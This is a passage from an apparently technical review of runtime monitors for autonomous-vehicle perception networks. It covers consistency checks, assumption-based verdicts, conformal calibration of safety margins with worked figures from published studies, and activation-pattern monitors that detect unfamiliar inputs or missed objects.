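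Steady misclassification has the same effect. Suppose the detector labels a pedestrian standing at the kerb as a post in every frame, with a confidence of 0.95 and a box that stays in place. A real post could produce the same trace. Once the pedestrian starts walking, a policy that posts do not move can reveal the error if the monitor can separate the object's motion from the car's, but by then the pedestrian may already be on the road.

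Consistency policies compare frames with one another, so an error that affects all frames equally can cancel out. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a stationary object and its perception system processes ten frames per second, so the true distance falls by 1.39 metres per frame. If the system overestimates every distance by 20%, the reported distance falls by 1.67 metres per frame, and a policy that compares this change with the car's speed can expose the error. If the system instead adds four metres to every distance, the reported distance still falls by 1.39 metres per frame, and the trace is the same as an accurate system would produce for an object four metres further away.

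At this speed, the emergency stop in the traffic-light example takes 26.2 metres. With a four-metre overestimate, an object 24 metres away would appear to be 28 metres away, so the car could satisfy a policy about keeping its stopping distance when it could no longer stop in time.

### The pedestrian behind the parked van

A violation proves that the outputs contain an error only if correct outputs would satisfy the policy in every possible scene. For example, people do not turn into cars, so if a track changes from pedestrian to car, the detector or the tracker has made a mistake.

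PerceMon's requirement that a confidently detected object must also have been in the previous frame doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van at four metres per second. Between two frames the child moves 40 centimetres, which can be enough to go from hidden to almost fully visible. The detector reports nobody in frame 30 and a pedestrian with confidence 0.92 in frame 31. Both outputs are correct, but the trace violates the requirement.

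The same trace could come from a detector that overlooked a visible child in frame 30. Together with the empty road, this gives two pairs of scenes that the monitor can't tell apart:

| Scene | Outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road, empty lists | correct | pass |
| Visible pedestrian whom the detector never reports | wrong | pass |
| Child hidden until frame 31, reported in frame 31 | correct | violation |
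| Child visible from frame 30, reported only in frame 31 | wrong | violation |

The monitor is sound in all four cases because each result is correct for the trace, but in the third case the violation is a false alarm about the network.

An engineer could exempt any new object whose box touches the box of a larger vehicle. This would remove the false alarm if the detector has reported the van, but it would also suppress a correct alarm when the detector had missed a visible child beside the van. It wouldn't remove the false alarm for a child who emerges from behind a hedge, unless the detector has a class for hedges. The car should keep the new box despite the alarm, because the child is really there.

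### What an assumption can recover

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) examines which policies still get trustworthy verdicts when the monitor receives messages over an unreliable channel that can lose, repeat, reorder or corrupt them. If a frame arrives twice, the verdict on a policy that requires the detector to report a pedestrian at some point stays the same, but the verdict on a policy that counts missed frames may change.

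A perception network is like an unreliable channel between the road and the monitor. A missed detection resembles corruption, since the frame arrives with the wrong contents. If the network can corrupt any number of frames in any way, then anything happening on the road could have produced a given series of object lists. Drawing a conclusion about the road therefore requires some limit on the network's errors.

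A monitor can take such a limit as an explicit assumption. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) does this for events the monitor cannot observe. The monitor considers only the runs that fit both the observations and the assumption. It returns "satisfied" if all of those runs satisfy the property, "violated" if all of them violate it, and "unknown" if some satisfy it and others violate it. If no run fits, it returns "out-of-model", which means the assumption was false.

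One of their abstract examples could describe a camera with hidden faults and a self-test. The policy forbids faults in the first 20 seconds and requires a successful self-test in the first ten. The assumption is that no fault occurs in the ten seconds after a successful test. The monitor receives successful tests at second 0, once between seconds 6 and 7, and once between seconds 15 and 16. The first rules out faults until second 10, the next until at least second 16, and the last until at least second 25. The monitor can therefore return "satisfied" at second 16, although it never observes faults directly. Without the assumption, it could never reach a verdict on this trace.

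For a detector, a useful assumption might be that it never misses a visible pedestrian for more than $k$ frames in a row. If $k+1$ successive lists then contain no pedestrian, no pedestrian stayed visible throughout those frames. With $k=2$, three such lists are enough, but someone could still have come into view after the first. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, the car travels 2.8 metres between the first list and the third. With $k=10$ the assumption is easier to defend, but the monitor needs eleven lists, and the car travels 13.9 metres between the first and the last.

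The assumption rules out persistent misses, and the monitor can sometimes detect that it is wrong. If the limit is two missed frames, and a pedestrian disappears for four and returns to the same place with nothing nearby that could have hidden them, the trace contradicts the assumption. But if the detector never reports the pedestrian, the trace contains no contradiction, so the monitor can't detect the assumption's most dangerous failures.

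Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, and Cimatti and colleagues suggest design models or data from the system in operation. For a detector, engineers could take labelled recordings and measure the longest run of missed frames for each visible pedestrian. They can't calculate this from the error rate per frame, because the cause of a miss, such as dark clothing at night, usually lasts for many frames. If a detector missed 10% of frames independently, it would miss three given consecutive frames only 0.1% of the time. If it can't recognise 1% of pedestrians at all, it breaks the limit for those pedestrians however large $k$ is.

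If 3,000 independently chosen pedestrians all stayed within the limit, engineers could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of similar pedestrians, in weather, lighting and places like those in the recordings, would exceed it. Luckcuck warns that an autonomous system can fail because of the "reality gap", the difference between the environment as engineers modelled it and the real one.

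Assumptions can also limit errors in measured values. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) presents monitors that accept imprecise or missing inputs, and tests them on car emissions and heart rates. The same approach could be applied to the constant distance error. If that error is at most four metres, a report of 28 metres means the true distance is between 24 and 32 metres. A policy requiring at least 20 metres is then satisfied, and one requiring 35 is violated. If the stopping distance is 26.2 metres, the result is unknown, whereas a monitor that ignored the possible error would have passed the car.

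### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a deterministic guarantee, one that rules out failures altogether, is infeasible in practice for systems with learned components because their surroundings are too uncertain. They propose a statistical guarantee for each policy $\varphi$:

$$P\big(\text{err}(\varphi)\le\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta.$$

The error in judging whether the system satisfies $\varphi$ is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence above $1-\delta$. This error can be an average over all inputs or an estimate for the current image. Bensalem and colleagues recommend the estimate for the current image when perception may fail at the same time as other components.

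The paper's case for the accuracy premise is strong, because nobody can list every scene a car might meet and failures of neural networks are easy to find. However, it is a position paper and doesn't prove that deterministic guarantees are impossible. It also leaves to future work the calculation that would combine its partial guarantees into one for the whole component. The argument doesn't apply to every guarantee a monitor gives, since soundness is deterministic, and so is a conclusion that follows from a stated assumption. For example, the proof for the lidar certificates described earlier rules out obstacles above a certain size if the distances are correct. The uncertainty then lies in whether the assumption is true.

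A small $\varepsilon$ can also be less reassuring than it looks. If $\varepsilon$ limits the share of wrong frames to 0.1%, a detector running at ten frames per second may still produce 36 wrong frames per hour. These might do no harm if they are spread over the hour, but if they are consecutive, they last 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres.

Probabilities can show how much the problem of identical traces matters, although they don't remove it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 road scenes contain a pedestrian, that the detector completely misses the pedestrian in two of them, and that every scene without a pedestrian produces empty lists. The lists are then empty in 9,902 scenes, two of which contain a pedestrian, so the probability that a scene with empty lists contains a pedestrian is about one in 5,000. A monitor that passes empty lists passes all 9,902 scenes, so its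 pass leaves that probability unchanged.

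## Can a monitor give a statistical guarantee about the road?

The one-in-5,000 figure depends on knowing which of the 10,000 scenes contained a pedestrian. A car in traffic doesn't have this information, but engineers can record drives and work out afterwards where the pedestrians were. Conformal calibration uses the errors measured on these recordings to set a safety margin that holds with a chosen probability.

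### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a monitor estimates the distance to the nearest pedestrian. An overestimate is dangerous, while an underestimate only makes the car more cautious. The engineers take recorded episodes with known true distances that they did not use to train the monitor. They pick one random moment in each episode and calculate a score, which is the size of the overestimate at that moment, or zero if there was none. They sort the scores and use one as the margin that the monitor subtracts from every estimate on the road.

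The choice of score relies on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new episode and the recorded ones are equally likely to have come in any order. Random draws from a single collection of drives meet this condition. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, explain the rule in terms of ranks. If there are $n$ recorded scores and one new one, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is therefore no larger than the $k$-th smallest recorded score with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. To allow a failure probability of $\alpha$, the engineers choose

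$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 1,066 calibration scenarios and 90% confidence, the margin is the 961st smallest score, because $1{,}067\times 0.9=960.3$, which rounds up to 961. A new overestimate has at most a $106/1{,}067$, or 9.9%, chance of exceeding this margin.

The rule's guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors, but a poor network gets a wide margin. The number of episodes limits the confidence engineers can ask for. They need at least nine episodes for 90% and 999 for 99.9%, because with fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores.

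The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Feldman and colleagues note that coverage for any one set follows a known distribution. With 1,066 scenarios, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%.

### Robustness and the first temporal-logic monitors

In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to rules written as formulas in signal temporal logic (STL). Their monitor predicts whether a vehicle is about to break such a rule. A neural network predicts the vehicle's next states from its past ones, and the monitor evaluates the formula on the past and predicted states together.

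To calculate an error score, the monitor needs a number from the formula instead of a yes or no. This number is the formula's robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $d\ge 10$ | $d-10$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two values |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two values |
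| $\varphi$ always holds during an interval | the smallest value in the interval |
| $\varphi$ holds at some point during an interval | the largest value in the interval |

If a car is 14, 11 and 12 metres from an obstacle over three frames, the robustness of "always at least 10 metres" is 1, because the car came within one metre of violating the rule.

Lindemann and colleagues' direct method uses the predicted robustness minus the true robustness as the score. The monitor reports that the vehicle will satisfy the formula only if the predicted robustness exceeds the margin. Their indirect method sets a margin for each predicted state and calculates the worst robustness within those margins. This can identify which part of a formula is at risk, but it has to divide the failure probability among all the predicted steps. For a simulated F-16 fighter, they predicted 200 steps with a total failure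 probability of 5%, which leaves 0.025% per step and requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. Even with the 5,680 flights they had, the rule selects the largest error at every step.

They also tested two neural-network controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane on a long bend. The 200 calibration runs for each controller were too few for the indirect method, so they used the direct method at 95% confidence. For a rule limiting how far the car could stray from the centre of the lane, the prediction error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs with each controller. For a rule about how quickly the car must return towards the centre, the error stayed within the margin in 98 runs with one controller and 92 with the other. Differences of this size could arise by chance in 100 runs.

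In these tests the monitor received the car's true position, and only the future was uncertain. For a perception monitor, the current state is uncertain too.

### Estimating safety from images

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertainty about the present. Its monitor uses its own neural network to estimate safety quantities, such as the clearance ahead, directly from images. It doesn't use the driving system's list of objects, so two roads that produce the same list can still produce different estimates. The monitor's network can also miss a pedestrian, but calibration compares its estimates with the true state of the scene, so the scores include such errors.

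At each step, the network estimates the robustness of seven conditions from recent images. The monitor uses these estimates to evaluate a formula about the past, then lowers the result by the margin. If the final number is at least zero, the monitor certifies the step as safe. Otherwise it returns "uncertain"; it never reports a violation.

Suppose the formula requires enough clearance at the current step and the four before it, and the estimated robustness values are 3.1, 2.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.8. Subtracting a margin of 1.6 from the smallest value, 1.9, leaves 0.3, so the monitor certifies the step. A margin of 2.1 leaves −0.2, so the monitor returns "uncertain" even though all five estimates are positive.

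### One calibration for many formulas

Operators may want to change the policies after a vehicle enters service. Hoxha and colleagues show that one calibration can cover a whole family of formulas. If every input to a minimum or maximum is too high by at most some amount, the result is too high by at most that amount, and lowering an input never raises the result. So if the margin makes every input a correct lower bound, any combination of these inputs with "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" also gives a correct lower bound.

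The formulas contain no negations, because negation would turn a lower bound on a distance into an upper bound and break the guarantee. An engineer therefore writes "at least 10 metres away" instead of "not within 10 metres".

For the calibration, the researchers divide each input's error by a scale factor so that speeds and distances are comparable. Each episode's score is the largest scaled overestimate among all the inputs, so a margin based on this score covers all of them at once.

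The usual alternative gives every input its own margin and divides the 10% failure probability among the inputs. For one condition over 17 steps, this leaves about 0.6% per step. Hoxha and colleagues used this method as a baseline. In their simulated test, it needed a margin of 6.68 for such a formula, while the better of their own monitors needed 0.56.

The published results use a separate margin for each formula, based only on errors in the inputs that the formula uses. The monitor can calculate this margin from stored errors without new data. It is never wider than the shared margin, but its 90% guarantee applies to only one formula at a time.

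### Current values or temporal summaries

Hoxha and colleagues compare two versions of the monitor. The rolling monitor estimates the seven current values and stores them to evaluate formulas over up to 17 steps. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates temporal summaries, such as the lowest clearance over the last five steps. There are 70 summaries, one for each combination of seven conditions, five window lengths and either "always" or "eventually". The researchers prove that these summaries contain the minimum information needed to compute every formula in the family using minima, maxima and similar operations.

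The rolling monitor's task is easier to learn, and its stored values support more formulas. However, it applies the margin before taking the minimum over time, so the margin must cover the largest error in the window, even if that error occurred when the clearance was ample. The semantic-basis monitor's margin covers only the error in the minimum.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot crossed a junction while three pedestrians converged on it. The monitor received overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels, with disturbances such as fog and noise. The researchers used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The second experiment used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, in scenarios of 8.8 seconds with ten steps per second. There were 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. For the condition on clearance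 ahead, the margins and the shares of steps certified safe were:

| Test and window | Semantic-basis: margin | Semantic-basis: certified | Rolling: margin | Rolling: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, 2 steps | 0.33 | 98.9% | 0.21 | 98.6% |
| Junction, 5 steps | 0.39 | 96.7% | 0.38 | 95.8% |
| Junction, 17 steps | 0.56 | 87.4% | 2.25 | 60.0% |
| Waymo, 2 steps | 0.81 | 98.1% | 0.91 | 98.1% |
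| Waymo, 5 steps | 0.82 | 96.9% | 1.64 | 91.0% |
| Waymo, 17 steps | 1.91 | 85.5% | 2.94 | 74.4% |

At the simulated junction, the rolling monitor had the smaller margin for two steps, but its margin was four times as wide for 17 steps. Some of this gap comes from how the monitor was calibrated. An engineer could instead calibrate the error in its final minimum, as in Lindemann and colleagues' direct method. This would never widen the margin and might narrow it considerably, but it would again cover only one formula.

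Almost every step in these rows was actually safe, so the results measure how often the monitor withholds a certificate on a safe road, not how often it certifies a dangerous one. Hoxha and colleagues also report no false certifications for a lane-change rule, but that rule had no unsafe steps to certify.

The researchers also used rendered overhead views of the recorded Waymo traffic instead of camera frames, so the network never had to find a pedestrian in dark clothing or through a wet lens. A car on the road has no overhead camera. It could draw such a view from its own perception network's output, but the view would omit any pedestrian that network missed. The experiment tests the monitor on real traffic movements but does not show how large the margins would be with real camera images.

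### One moment or a whole episode

The guarantee behind these results is that the lower bound is correct with at least 90% probability at a random step in a random episode. The bound may therefore be wrong at about nine of the 88 steps in an average Waymo scenario.

Hoxha and colleagues also calibrate for a stronger guarantee, that the bound is correct at every step of an episode with 90% probability. They then score each episode by its largest overestimate at any step, which makes the margins much wider. For clearance ahead over five steps of the Waymo data, the semantic-basis monitor's margin grows from 0.82 to 6.36.

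The effect on the share of certified steps is larger for conditions that traffic often violates. The paper groups three conditions as safety-critical and labels them only $p_s$, $p_\tau$ and $p_h$. Over five steps of the Waymo data, the semantic-basis monitor certified:

| Condition | Truly safe steps | Certified, random-step guarantee | Certified, whole-episode guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearance ahead | 100% | 96.9% | 64.1% |
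| $p_s$ | 96% | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| $p_\tau$ | 62% | 32.6% | 4.3% |
| $p_h$ | 40% | 21.2% | 3.6% |
| $p_s$, $p_\tau$ and $p_h$ together | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

With all three safety-critical conditions and the stronger guarantee, the monitor is always uncertain and therefore no use to the car.

Hoxha and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that the rolling monitor regains its advantage in both experiments under the stronger guarantee. On the Waymo data, the rolling monitor certified 75.4% of steps for clearance ahead, compared with 64.1% for the semantic-basis monitor. At the simulated junction, the semantic-basis monitor had the smaller margin and certified more steps in every row.

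An episode in the Waymo data lasts 8.8 seconds, so an hour of driving contains about 409 episodes. If 10% of them had an incorrect bound at any point, about 41 episodes per hour would be affected. An incorrect bound matters most when it causes an unsafe step to be certified, which never happened in the tests under the whole-episode guarantee.

### Unsafe moments certified as safe

Under the random-step guarantee, unsafe steps did receive certificates. For $p_s$, 96% of the Waymo steps were truly safe, the semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0%, and 98.5% of its certificates were correct. These figures sound reassuring, but for every 1,000 steps they imply the following:

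| | Certified safe | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 837 | 123 | 960 |
| Unsafe | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Of the 850 certificates, 1.5% (12.75 before rounding) were wrong. Only 40 steps were unsafe, so the monitor certified $12.75/40=31.9\%$ of the unsafe steps. Hoxha and colleagues report the same figure as the false-positive rate.

This is consistent with 90% coverage. The monitor can certify an unsafe step only if its lower bound is wrong, and the guarantee allows wrong bounds at 10% of all steps. Since only 4% of steps were unsafe, the monitor could have certified every one of them and still met the guarantee. In general,

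$$P(\text{certified}\mid\text{unsafe})\le\frac{\alpha}{P(\text{unsafe})},$$

and here the right-hand side is $0.10/0.04=2.5$. A probability can never exceed 1, so the guarantee places no limit at all on the errors in unsafe moments.

The other safety-critical conditions fit this explanation. The monitor certified 7.4% of the unsafe steps for $p_\tau$, where 38% of steps were unsafe, and 2.0% for $p_h$, where 60% were. Networks often learn rare situations less well because they have fewer examples, which would tend to make the estimates worst in the few steps where $p_s$ failed. The published figures don't establish the cause, however.

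*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine. Predictions of the course of Alzheimer's disease met their coverage target on average because two errors cancelled out. The margins were wider than necessary for most patients and too narrow for a high-risk minority.

Coverage doesn't guarantee that most certificates are correct either. For $p_\tau$, the baseline with separate margins certified only 0.1% of steps, and almost a quarter of those certificates were wrong. These errors hardly affect coverage because it is calculated over all steps.

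An engineer could ask for more coverage. Certifying at most 10% of the unsafe steps for $p_s$ would require $\alpha=0.10\times0.04=0.004$. The margin would then be the 1,063rd smallest of the 1,066 scores instead of the 961st, and the monitor would certify fewer safe steps.

A more direct method is to calibrate on unsafe cases alone, as Feldman and colleagues did for quadcopters. People watched flights and stopped any that became unsafe. The monitor raises an alarm when the quadcopter's state is close enough to one of those recorded unsafe states, and calibration sets the distance so that the alarm misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights. For $p_s$, one random step from each of the 1,066 calibration scenarios would give about 43 unsafe steps. An engineer could certify a new step only if the monitor's estimate for it is above the 40th smallest estimate among those 43. The monitor would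 then certify at most 10% of unsafe steps on average, although with only 43 cases the true share could differ by several percentage points.

This approach requires choosing in advance which group of cases matters. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. A monitor calibrated on unsafe steps in general could still fail for most unsafe steps that involve children.

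### Changes in weather and place

Hoxha and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenarios at random from the same part of the Waymo data, so exchangeability is a reasonable assumption there. The assumption fails when a car moves from a dry city to a snowy one. It also fails during a long spell of rain, because hours of wet road are not a random sample of a year's driving. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage failed even when only the proportions of the classes changed. For a car, such a change could come from entering a district with many more cyclists.

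In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used a form of conformal calibration to set the confidence threshold of the YOLO detector so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, YOLO missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for each night-time condition brought the misses back to 20%, but YOLO then reported between 43 and 117 non-existent objects per image. Separate calibration also requires the car to know which condition applies, and the researchers could not recognise fog from the camera alone. Even when the car knows the condition, some limits on missed objects are unattainable because no threshold can recover an object that the detector never reports.

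Engineers who can't calibrate for every condition can widen the margin to allow for a limited change in conditions. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume a known limit $\varepsilon$ on the difference between calibration and deployment. One measure of this is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two settings. Under this measure, a margin that holds with 95% probability in calibration holds with at least $95\%-\varepsilon$ in deployment. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 1,066 calibration scenarios, a 90% guarantee requires setting the margin at the 1,014th smallest score.

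Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the allowed failure probability, here 0.10, no finite margin is enough. The new setting could produce arbitrarily large errors in 10% of cases, and none of them would appear in the recordings.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on simulated flights with more noise than the calibration flights. With $\varepsilon=0.142$ and a target of 80%, their robust version of the direct method reached the target and the ordinary version did not. They estimated the size of the shift from samples of both sets of flights, but engineers have no such samples for a city where the car has never driven. In a later paper, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that $\varepsilon$ is often not known exactly beforehand and leave the engineer to choose it. The guarantee doesn't cover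 shifts larger than the chosen $\varepsilon$.

Other methods try to adjust to the change during use. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new setting, which a fleet of cars could collect easily. Adaptive methods widen the margin after an error exceeds it and narrow it otherwise. *When World Models Lie* (2026) combines such a method with prior calibration and proves a limit on the share of steps at which the error exceeds the margin. Its monitor predicts the next step in a network's internal representation, so it can measure its error as soon as that step arrives. A monitor that estimates the distance to a pedestrian can't measure its error this way. If it overlooks the pedestrian, the car has no true distance to compare with the estimate, so the margin does not widen.

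## What does looking inside the network add?

When a detector misses a pedestrian, its list of objects has no entry for that person, but the network has still processed the part of the image that shows them. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. Two road scenes can produce identical lists of objects but different activations, so a monitor that reads the activations can distinguish some scenes that a black-box monitor can't.

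Most activation monitors compare the network's activations with those from the training images and raise an alarm if the match is poor, rather than searching the activations for a missed pedestrian. Engineers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". Snow would be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on dry roads, as would a type of vehicle that no training image contains. The network's output often doesn't show that an input is out-of-distribution. For example, the digit classifier confidently assigned digits to pictures of clothing.

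### On-off patterns

An early activation monitor, by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, stores only whether each neuron is on or off. Many networks replace every negative activation with zero, so a neuron counts as on if its activation is positive and off if it is zero. The method has four steps:

1. After training, the engineers run the training images through the network again.
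2. For each correctly classified image, they record which neurons in a layer near the output are on. Four neurons might give the pattern 1011.
3. The monitor stores a separate set of patterns for each class.
4. During operation, the network classifies an image, and the monitor compares its pattern with the stored patterns for that class. It raises an alarm if every stored pattern differs in more than a chosen number of neurons.

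If the monitor tolerates one difference, the stored pattern 1011 also covers 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010. It doesn't cover 0111, which differs in two places.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. For a test set of 10,000 images, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Differences tolerated | Alarms | Alarms about wrong answers | Wrong answers without an alarm |
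|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

When the monitor is set to allow more deviation from familiar patterns, its alarms are more likely to indicate errors, but it misses more errors. At the most tolerant setting, 41 of its 60 alarms were for digits the network had read correctly, and it missed 100 of the network's 119 errors because their patterns were familiar.

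The results for stop signs from a German traffic-sign dataset were better. When the monitor tolerated no differences, it raised alarms on 32.9% of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.1% of those. When it tolerated three differences, it raised alarms on 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 54.5% of those. The percentages are consistent with a test of 240 images, in which the wider tolerance removed 66 of 71 false alarms and lost two of eight correct ones. With so few errors, one or two images could change the result noticeably.

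### Boxes around the training activations

On-off patterns treat an activation of 0.1 and one of 50 alike. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron for each class. With two neurons, these ranges form a rectangle, and with more neurons they form a box in as many dimensions. The following activations come from their own small example, with the classes renamed "pedestrian" and "post":

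| Class | Activations from training | Range of neuron 1 | Range of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| post | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Now suppose the network labels four new images as pedestrians:

| Activations | Monitor's response |
|---|---|
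| (0.45, 0.47) | accepts |
| (0.45, 0.60) | rejects, because neuron 2 is too high |
| (0.02, 0.30) | rejects, because the point is in the box for posts |
| (0.30, 0.51) | accepts |

The last response, (0.30, 0.51), is questionable because the combination is new. In training, neuron 1 was at 0.30 only when neuron 2 was at 0.45. The box accepts the response because it checks each neuron separately.

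Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping the training points into clusters and drawing a box around each. If (0.30, 0.45) forms its own cluster, the box for the other three pedestrians spans 0.38 to 0.52 in the first coordinate and 0.48 to 0.51 in the second. The monitor then rejects (0.30, 0.51), but it also rejects (0.45, 0.47), which is just below the new box. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to avoid these false alarms, but larger boxes also accept more unfamiliar inputs. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) measures how well the training points cover each box and adds a third verdict, "uncertain".

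The monitor never rejects an image the engineers used to build it. If no further image of a known class could enlarge the boxes, every rejection would be justified, but no one can confirm that condition for all the pedestrians a car might meet. An acceptance proves much less, since an object of an unknown class can produce activations inside a box.

To test the method, Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. Building the boxes from the test images as well as the training images eliminated false alarms on known classes and often barely changed how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor found. The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few to fill out the boxes, and rare road users would pose the same problem. For the traffic signs, the researchers used coarser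 clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

### A box as the premise of a proof

A 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes another use for such boxes. Proving a property of a whole network is hard partly because an image has so many pixels. Engineers can instead start the proof at the monitored layer and assume that its activations are inside the box. The monitor then checks this assumption during the drive.

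Suppose the two neurons in the example feed a steering output equal to $3v_1-2v_2$. Inside the box for pedestrians, the output ranges from $-0.12$, at $v_1=0.30$ and $v_2=0.51$, to $0.66$, at $v_1=0.52$ and $v_2=0.45$. Whenever the monitor accepts an image, the steering output must therefore lie between these values, even if the image is unlike any the engineers have tested.

Passing a limit check can support a deterministic guarantee that the steering output is within its limits, but it doesn't establish that the steering suits the road. A value of 0.5, for example, is within the limits whether the road bends or runs straight.

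### Tolerating small changes in the image

When Cheng tried activation monitors on a small race track, slight changes in lighting caused false alarms. The training images were enough for the network to learn to drive, but not for the monitor to learn the full range of normal activations. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) therefore builds the monitor from intervals instead of single values.

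Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1-x_2$ from two pixels, and a training image has $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$. The activation is 0.6. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, the lowest possible activation is $2\times0.45-0.45=0.45$ and the highest is $2\times0.55-0.35=0.75$. The monitor extends its box to include this whole interval. For a deeper network, the method computes each layer's intervals from those of the previous layer. An on-off monitor can also use these intervals, accepting a neuron as either on or off if its interval includes values on both sides of the threshold.

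If no pixel differs by more than $\Delta$ from its value in some training image, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm:

$$|x_i-x_i^{\text{train}}|\le\Delta\ \text{for every pixel } i\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no alarm}.$$

Like a proof of local robustness, the guarantee covers only images that differ slightly from chosen ones. Cheng also allows engineers to measure that difference at a later layer, where it may correspond better to what the image shows. The guarantee doesn't ensure an alarm for unfamiliar images. The intervals can be wider than the true range of activations, and wider intervals make the monitor accept more images.

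On the track, the network computed waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images, and the new construction reduced this to 0.125%. At ten frames per second, false alarms would fall from about 223 per hour to 45. The new monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, although Cheng doesn't give the detection rates. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but rarely raised correct ones.

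### Monitors for driving detectors

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, extend the box method to object detectors, which classify each object in an image rather than the image as a whole. They use several boxes together so that the region of familiar activations can have gaps and an irregular shape. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, the monitor reads layers near the output of Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of an image and then classifies each one. Schotschneider and colleagues describe its results on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K as strong and its computing overhead as minimal, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

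BAM checks for unfamiliar objects, such as an animal that the detector has labelled as a pedestrian. If the detector proposes no region around a real pedestrian, BAM has no features to check against its boxes. Finding missed objects requires a monitor that examines the whole scene.

Yatbaz and his co-authors have developed monitors that use the internal layers of lidar detectors. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2024 version, tested on KITTI and nuScenes, that identified missed objects better from the detector's early layers than from its final layer. The researchers attribute this to the finer spatial detail in early layers, which matters because lidar points are sparse. Another possible reason is that a network that fails to detect a pedestrian has already suppressed most of the evidence by its last layers.

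*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) adds information from earlier frames. Its monitor summarises the activations in each channel of the chosen layers with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small neural network takes these summaries for four successive frames and estimates the probability that the detector has missed something. Unlike the box monitors, it learns from the detector's mistakes. The researchers ran a fixed detector, CenterPoint, on labelled scenes and marked a frame as an error if CenterPoint missed any road user in a corridor ahead, 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. A detection more than three metres from the true position counted as a miss.

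They tested the monitor on 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 918, or 15.3%, contained such an error. The monitor's alarm threshold determines how many errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises. The published rates imply the following:

| Error frames found | Alarms on frames without an error | Chance of an error after an alarm | Chance of an error without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% | 11% |
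| 80% | 50.2% | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% | 4% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor raises an alarm on almost 80% of frames. The chance of an error is 18% when there is an alarm, compared with 15% overall, and this difference is too small to justify braking. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because the chance of an error is then only 4%. To find 99% of the errors, every version of the monitor had to raise alarms on more than 90% of the error-free frames.

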